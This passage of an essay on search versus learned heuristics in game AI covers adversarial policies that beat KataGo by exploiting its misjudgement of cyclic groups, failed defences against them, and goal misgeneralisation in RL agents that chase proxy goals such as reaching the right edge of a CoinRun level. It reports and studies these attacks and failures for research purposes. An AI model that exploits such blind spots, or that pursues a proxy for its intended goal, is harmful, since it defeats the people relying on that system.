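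Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary, which exploited KataGo's errors in evaluating *cyclic groups*. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a group that formed a closed loop, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

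This adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary is a weak player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned its strategy from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

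More search corrected some of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

Those games came from an early version of the adversary. After training against longer searches, the adversary set traps that took longer to close. In games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Searchless chess networks also miss longer mates more often, but even with a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in five positions from games it had lost at a million. Wang and colleagues picked these positions because search had already failed there,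 so they don't show how often a billion visits would fail overall.

### How a search inherits an error

KataGo uses its network to evaluate the positions where its search stops. Suppose it can either save a surrounded loop of stones, which wins the game, or gain a few points elsewhere, which loses it. The network wrongly evaluates the loop as safe, so it rates saving the loop at 0.97 and playing elsewhere at 0.99.

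A deeper search evaluates many more positions, but most of them still contain the same loop, and the network overrates all of these for the same reason. Averaging the estimates doesn't cancel this shared error, as it could if the errors were independent.

The search can correct the mistake only if its lines reach the capture, or get close enough for the network to detect it. If 1 in 100 simulations through the losing move ends in the capture and returns 0, the move's average falls from 0.99 to 0.98, still above the saving move's value. If 3 in 100 do, the average falls to 0.96, below the saving move's value. The policy network can delay the correction by giving the capturing moves low probabilities. Once the search finds the capture, its selection rule sends more simulations there, which may explain why KataGo's confidence often drops so suddenly.

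Self-play may preserve the error. If the network fails to detect when a loop is in danger, neither side is likely to attack one, so self-play produces few games that would correct the mistake. The network then trains on the search's visit shares, which reflect the same misjudgement.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. The improved networks defended well against the original adversary, but not against new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because a convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by combining local information in a way that fails for large loops.

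| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Newly trained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Newly trained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same, after further training | 4,096 | 4% |
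| Transformer | Newly trained | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. All the attacks in the table used cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and then couldn't legally recapture. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched for longer.

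The transformer also lost, so convolution isn't the only possible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that always plays an opponent with its own strengths and weaknesses may never explore these positions. Defending against one fixed attack took little computation, but a new adversary could find weaknesses in each defended program, often with a small fraction of the computation used for the defence.

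For a given attacker, KataGo generally lost less often when it searched more. Search also made Rubin's card-game program harder to exploit. The Go results therefore don't justify preferring a player without search, but they do show that search can't be relied on to correct a faulty evaluation. Human beginners can easily learn to defend a cyclic group, so KataGo's problem seems to lie more in its evaluation than in its search.

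More recent games against people add little to this evidence. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in July 2026. He had studied the program for months, but he won the deciding game with calm, territorial play and said he couldn't be confident of repeating the result. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a livestream in which the champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players and making messy moves. This method resembles the cyclic attack, but Ke was making a claim, not reporting a test.

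### Skilled play towards the wrong goal

In the Go experiments, the goal stayed the same but the program misjudged how to reach it. A program can also play skilfully towards the wrong goal. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new environment but pursues something that only coincided with the reward in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. The player starts at the left of each level, and during training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and monsters but ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

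The same happened in mazes. An agent that had trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

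These agents had little information to distinguish the intended goal from the other one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal of opening chests with a *proxy goal* that also rewards collecting keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy goal usually leads to long detours.

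More varied training can fix the problem without adding search. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed at random in the rightmost fifth of each level. The agent then learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which the agent keeps learning on the changed levels without receiving reward information there. The paper presents this as correcting the goal.

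In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues found channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in mazes where the cheese was somewhere else. When the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the network usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training. The network could therefore represent the cheese's location and still head for the top right.

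Shard theory predicted this kind of behaviour, but goal misgeneralisation doesn't show that a network is made of heuristics, because a network that planned its route internally could also have learned to plan towards the top right corner.

### One maze, two rewards

Suppose a maze has a junction with dead ends two steps to the left and two steps to the right. During training, the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, reduced by 10 per cent for each step after the first. Going right is worth 0.90, because the reward arrives on the second step. Taking one step left and then turning back adds two steps, so it is worth $0.9^3\approx0.73$.

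The designer now moves the reward to the left-hand end.

| First step | Value with the old reward | Value with the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.73 |

A planner with the correct map and the new reward recalculates these values and goes left on its first attempt. A policy network that learned to go right at this junction with probability 0.99 keeps doing so. If each attempt ends at the first dead end, the network needs 100 attempts on average to get its first reward. With REINFORCE, attempts without reward don't change the network, so it can't start to adapt until it gets that first reward.

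A learned value function has the same problem if a program uses it greedily, because its stored values describe the old reward. Search removes the problem here only because it reaches the new reward within a few steps. If the reward were 20 steps away and the search stopped after 5, the program would still depend on the old values to evaluate the positions where the search stopped.

### Who knew the goal?

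The maze comparison is unfair to the policy. The designer gave the planner the reward's location and the maze's rules, whereas the policy had to infer the goal from training and had no information about the change. The same problem applies to Horde, a chess variant that Mészáros and colleagues also tested. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture every pawn instead of giving checkmate. The network had learned only ordinary chess, but it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. It was rated 127 points below the weakest search program in the tournament.

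That program was Fairy-Stockfish, which has built-in support for Horde. Ordinary Stockfish can't play the variant because it aims for checkmate. A programmer had given the search Horde's rules and goal, but the network received neither.

A fairer test would make the planner learn its goal from the same experience as the policy. In CoinRun's original levels, "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explain the rewards equally well. A planner that learned the second goal would also run past a coin in the middle. MuZero's planner learns to predict rewards from play, so it could make the same mistake despite searching. Hamrick and colleagues also found that planning did little to help MuZero in new mazes. Alternatively, designers could give a policy the goal as an input and train it on many goals, so that it could switch goals without retraining.

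The planner's advantage is still useful in practice for board games, because people can state the rules and the winning condition exactly. A search can immediately apply a new winning condition to any line of play it follows to the end of the game.

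## What game results say about expected-utility maximisation

It is tempting to draw a lesson about decision theory from searchless networks. If a network that never looks ahead can play chess well, perhaps players that maximise expected utility lose to players that follow heuristics. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. A trained network plays well without search and beats some programs that search.
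2. A player that doesn't search follows heuristics and doesn't maximise expected utility.
3. A player that searches does maximise expected utility.
4. So heuristics beat expected-utility maximisation in games.
5. Whatever wins in games will also win elsewhere.

The evidence supports the opening claim, but mostly for searches with poor evaluations, such as those in the AlphaGo and Gin Rummy comparisons. Adding search to the same network usually made it stronger. Even if networks without search had won every match, the conclusion about expected utility wouldn't follow.

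### A description of choices, not a method

The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average utility $U$ of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

A player could calculate this sum for every move, or it could choose the same moves without doing the calculation. Decision theorists usually mean the second when they talk about expected-utility maximisation. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that the standard theory uses expected utility to assess the results of decision procedures and doesn't propose it as a procedure.

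The best-known reason for describing choices as expected-utility maximisation is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. It assumes that a player's preferences between *lotteries*, which are gambles with known probabilities, meet four conditions. First, the player can compare any two lotteries. Second, if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Third, if it prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, some gamble between winning and losing is exactly as good to it as a draw. Fourth, mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers. Any player that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

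If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, the utility of a draw is the chance of winning at which a player is indifferent between taking the draw and gambling on a win or a loss. A player that gives up a certain draw only when its chance of winning is above 50 per cent values the draw at 0.5. If a tournament gave 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, a player maximising its expected points would give up the draw at any chance above one third. If a line of play wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses, the first player takes the draw and the second takes the gamble, although both rank the three results in the same order.

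A player can make the same moves as an expected-utility maximiser without doing any arithmetic. Shannon's dictionary, which stores the right move for every chess position, calculates nothing during play, yet a perfect maximiser could have made the same choices. A policy network is a compressed, imperfect version of that dictionary.

A real network may not meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose it prefers a guaranteed draw to a 55 per cent chance of winning in one position, but gives up a guaranteed draw for a 45 per cent chance of winning in another. No single value for a draw is consistent with both choices. The network can still be described as maximising expected utility if utility depends on the moves as well as the result, with a utility of 1 for every game the network would play and 0 for all others. But the same approach makes a program that always plays the first legal move a perfect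 maximiser, so the description no longer distinguishes one player from another.

The comparison is meaningful only if we fix the utility in advance, and in a game the natural choice is the score. The higher a player's average score, the closer it comes to maximising expected utility. If a network that doesn't search outscored every searching program against the same opponents, it would be the best maximiser among them, at least in the theorem's sense.

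We can also infer little from the theorem about what happens inside a player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that several philosophers object to the step from "we can represent this person as having these utilities" to "this person has them". The same choices can also be represented as those of a person who has incoherent beliefs and doesn't maximise expected utility. So a network's good play isn't evidence that it contains a utility function, nor does lacking one suggest that its choices are incoherent.

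### Searchless players that do the calculation

Suppose instead that "maximising expected utility" means actually calculating the sum. Many searchless players do that too, including the one-ply player of Ruoss and colleagues that averages over bands of win percentage. With three bands instead of 128, the calculation might look like this:

| Move | Probability of 10% band | Probability of 50% band | Probability of 90% band | Expected win percentage |
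|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 54% |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 58% |

When the program plays Y, it maximises *estimated* expected utility, using probabilities from a network that learned Stockfish's judgements. DQN does much the same, with Atari points as the utility. A program can also search without maximising expected utility. For example, one that looks only for a forced mate doesn't average over outcomes.

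The chess results slightly favour expected-utility maximisation, since every network in the comparison was stronger with one-ply look-ahead than when it played the move its policy ranked highest. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of maximising, because one-ply look-ahead also uses more computation. Comparing values can also make play worse when the optimiser's curse is strong, as it did for MuZero in Sokoban.

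### An ideal maximiser can't lose by its own standard

An ideal maximiser has unlimited computation and picks the best of all possible policies. If some heuristic $h$ would score better than anything else, the ideal player can simply adopt it, so its expected score $V$ satisfies

$$V(\text{ideal})=\max_f V(f)\ \ge\ V(h)$$

This is true by definition, but the ideal player can still lose individual games through bad luck. Because its expectations depend on its beliefs, a wrong belief about the opponent can also make it score less than a heuristic that happens to suit that opponent.

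Two ideal players can also do worse together than two limited ones. In one version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If ideal players know there are ten rounds, both defect in the last one, since nothing comes after it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first, so each ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would get by always cooperating. Neither could have done better by changing its own strategy alone, so neither has failed by its own standard. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) cites a proof that essentially cooperative play can be stable between players with limited memory. Two players can't both do worse in chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

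No real program is ideal. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game. It would eventually find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time under tournament rules. A searchless network that beats such a program has beaten a bad way of trying to maximise expected utility.

### Choosing the best program for a machine

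Russell and Subramanian therefore apply the standard to programs instead of moves. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that can run on it, and $\mathbf{E}$ the environments the program may face. A *bounded-optimal* player runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where $V$ is the expected utility that the program achieves on that machine, including any losses on time. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the set contains at most about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ programs. Most don't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score against a given set of opponents. Nobody knows which one it is or how much it searches. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's measure of success and say that an explicit copy of it inside the program is "by no means required".

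They prove a simple version of the result for a program that can choose among ready-made decision procedures. If procedure $i$ takes time $t_i$ and produces decisions of expected quality $q_i$, and each second costs $c$, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest value of

$$q_i-c\,t_i$$

Suppose a game program has an expected score of 0.50 if it immediately plays its network's first choice, 0.60 if it searches for 2 seconds, and 0.64 if it searches for 10 seconds.

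| Cost per second | First choice | 2-second search | 10-second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.598 | **0.630** |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.58** | 0.54 |
| 0.06 | **0.50** | 0.48 | 0.04 |

When time spent searching reduces utility enough, the program that maximises expected utility is the one that doesn't search. The heuristic then beats search because it achieves higher expected utility, so its success can't be evidence against expected-utility maximisation.

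When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running any single one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that reads addresses with neural networks and must finish each one before the next letter arrives, at a time that can't be predicted exactly. A slow network reads more accurately but may not finish in time. At the most productive arrival rate, running a well-chosen sequence of networks from fast to slow did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, because a quick answer was available if the next letter came early. A chess program short of time can likewise take a first choice of move from its policy network and use search to improve on it until time runs out.

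*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also bases its case against internal search on which program scores best under a limit, so it still measures success by score.

### When another search step isn't worth it

A program that can search also has to decide when to stop. I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could treat each further piece of search as a purchase, made only if the expected improvement in the move is worth the cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a calculation and continuing in the best way afterwards, minus the cost of all those calculations. The program should stop when no calculation has a positive value. If only one more calculation is possible, the value is

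$$\mathrm{VOC}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mu'_a\Big]-\max_a\mu_a-c$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the current estimate for move $a$, $\mu'_a$ is the estimate after the calculation, and $c$ is the cost.

Suppose a program has examined move A thoroughly and values it at 0.60. Move B is equally likely to be worth 0.30 or 0.70, and one more search would show which. If the program searches, it will switch from A to B half the time, which raises its expected result by 0.05, to $0.5\times0.70+0.5\times0.60=0.65$. If the time spent searching would reduce the expected result by 0.08 later in the game, searching loses 0.03 overall, and a maximiser should play A immediately. If B could be worth only 0.45 or 0.55, the search would gain nothing even if it took no time, because the program would play A either way.

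Judging calculations one at a time can make a program stop searching too soon. Suppose a win is worth 1, move A is worth 0.60, and a sacrifice wins only if neither of two defences refutes it. Each defence has an independent 50 per cent chance of refuting the sacrifice, and each check lowers the program's payoff by 0.02. If the program checks one defence and finds that it fails, the sacrifice still has only a 50 per cent chance of winning. The program would play A anyway, so a single check seems worthless. But if the program checks the second defence whenever the first fails, it finds a winning sacrifice one time in four and gains 0.40 when it does. The average gain is 0.10, while the checks, 1.5 on average, lower the payoff by 0.03.

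*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that whenever the one-step test recommends more calculation, the best possible policy also calculates further, but that policy may also continue when the test recommends stopping. It also shows that the best policy's average number of calculations can't exceed the gain from perfect information divided by the cost per calculation. In the sacrifice example, that limit is $0.10/0.02=5$. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points to a complication in game trees, where a calculation can both change the current estimates and open up further lines to examine.

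The value of examining a move can depend on the other moves available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a program chooses among option X, which is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, option Y, which is worth 1.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, and a safe option of known value. Examining X or Y reveals its value but subtracts 0.2 from the result. If the safe option is worth 0, the program should examine X first, for an expected net result of 1.05 instead of 1.01. If the safe option is worth 1, it should examine Y first, for 1.20 instead of 1.14. A rule that scores each option only on its own record can't make both choices correctly.

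The selection rule in UCT comes from a problem like choosing among slot machines, where every pull of a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so Hay and colleagues argue that the rule avoids unpromising moves too much. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop simulating. Their own rules for choosing simulations did better in one-shot decisions and in Go. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports that earlier researchers got significantly better results by applying value of information to the first move of each simulation.

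But calculating these values is often impractical. According to *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), the one-step value of a single simulation is often zero, and the method needs a probability model of what simulations will show, which may be hard to get. The calculation also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision. A practical program therefore controls its search with heuristics, such as AlphaGo's rule of searching longer when the most visited move didn't have the highest value.

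### What makes games special

The remaining step is to generalise from games to other decisions. Five features of games affect how search compares with learned heuristics, and they don't all favour the same method.

Exact rules mainly help search, because they let a program generate future positions without error. They also help training, since a program can play itself millions of times and an engine can label any number of positions. Without exact rules, search has to rely on a learned simulator, whose errors can compound, while a heuristic can still learn from recorded experience. This makes heuristics relatively stronger, provided the records cover the situations that matter.

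Learned heuristics and explicit search both benefit when the goal is given. All of the training can target one definition of success, and a search can apply that definition exactly to finished games. If the goal changes but someone can state the new one, search has the advantage, because the heuristic still reflects the old goal. If nobody can state the goal precisely, an explicit maximiser loses much of its advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether there is always one correct way to trade off goods such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and a search would need numbers for all of them. With a learned heuristic, nobody has to write those numbers down, but the heuristic may acquire the wrong goal from training.

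Games are easy to repeat, which favours learned heuristics more than anything else on the list. The computation used to train a network can be spread over any number of games, and the network can learn from positions like those it will meet. Repetition also makes average score a sensible measure. Over 10,000 independent games, a player's average will usually be within 0.01 of its expected score, but you can learn almost nothing about that expected score from a single game. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and each choice has different possible outcomes, so a heuristic has less experience to draw on, although reliable probabilities for a search would also be hard to get. The long-run argument for maximising expected utility is weaker for such choices too. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't depend on repetition, so anyone who accepts its conditions still has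 a reason to maximise expected utility in a one-off decision.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a program can list and check every one. Someone replying to a letter has no list of possible replies. Search must then rely on a heuristic to suggest candidates, and the more candidates it compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose value it has overestimated (the optimiser's curse). Losing the complete list of options therefore hurts search most, though a policy network that gives a probability to every legal move would also need a different design.

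When a game has a clear ending, search can reach positions whose values are known exactly, which is probably why a little search prevented most of KataGo's early passes. Endings also provide correct training labels, which is how AlphaZero could start from random parameters. When consequences continue indefinitely, search has to stop at an estimate, and searching deeper may not remove an error that affects all the estimates. Learned heuristics also become less reliable, because no final result corrects their training.

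Games are close to ideal for search during play, which makes the strength of searchless networks more impressive. They are also close to ideal for training, and a decision outside games may lack both advantages. Applying the results to medicine or business requires knowing which features of games are missing there and to what extent, which the term "expected-utility maximiser" doesn't specify.

### Spending a fixed budget

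A supporter of learned heuristics could accept all this and reply that the question was always whether a designer should use a given amount of computation for training, a larger network or search. Games are a fair test of that because both players have the same rules and the same goal, and researchers can run thousands of games to measure a small difference in score.

This is a good reply, and it can be stated in terms of bounded optimality. The test has to fix the machine, the time per move, the opponents and the computation available for training. Few of the chess experiments do. They usually compare the same network with and without search and give the searching version more time, which measures how much search helps but not how best to use a fixed amount of time and computation. At Leela's speeds in the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, a limit of 10 milliseconds per move would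 allow between 2 and 34 simulations, depending on how many positions the program could evaluate at once. The tournament has no rating for a search that short.

AlphaGo's larger policy network was better on its own but much worse inside a time-limited search, so the best network depended on what else had to be computed in the time available. Jones's result in Hex goes further by measuring how much computation in training can substitute for computation during play, which lets a designer compare the two.

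The best design on one machine may lose on another. Russell and Subramanian suggest a looser standard, under which a program has the right basic design if speeding up its machine by some constant factor would let it match any rival, however complex the problem becomes. Suppose a searchless Hex player needs a machine four times as fast to match a searching one on a 9×9 board. If it still needs only four times the speed on 11×11 and 13×13 boards, the two designs are equally sound by this standard. If the factor rises to 40 and then 400, the searchless design is falling behind. Hex and Go can provide this test because they can be played on boards of different sizes, whereas chess has only one board size.
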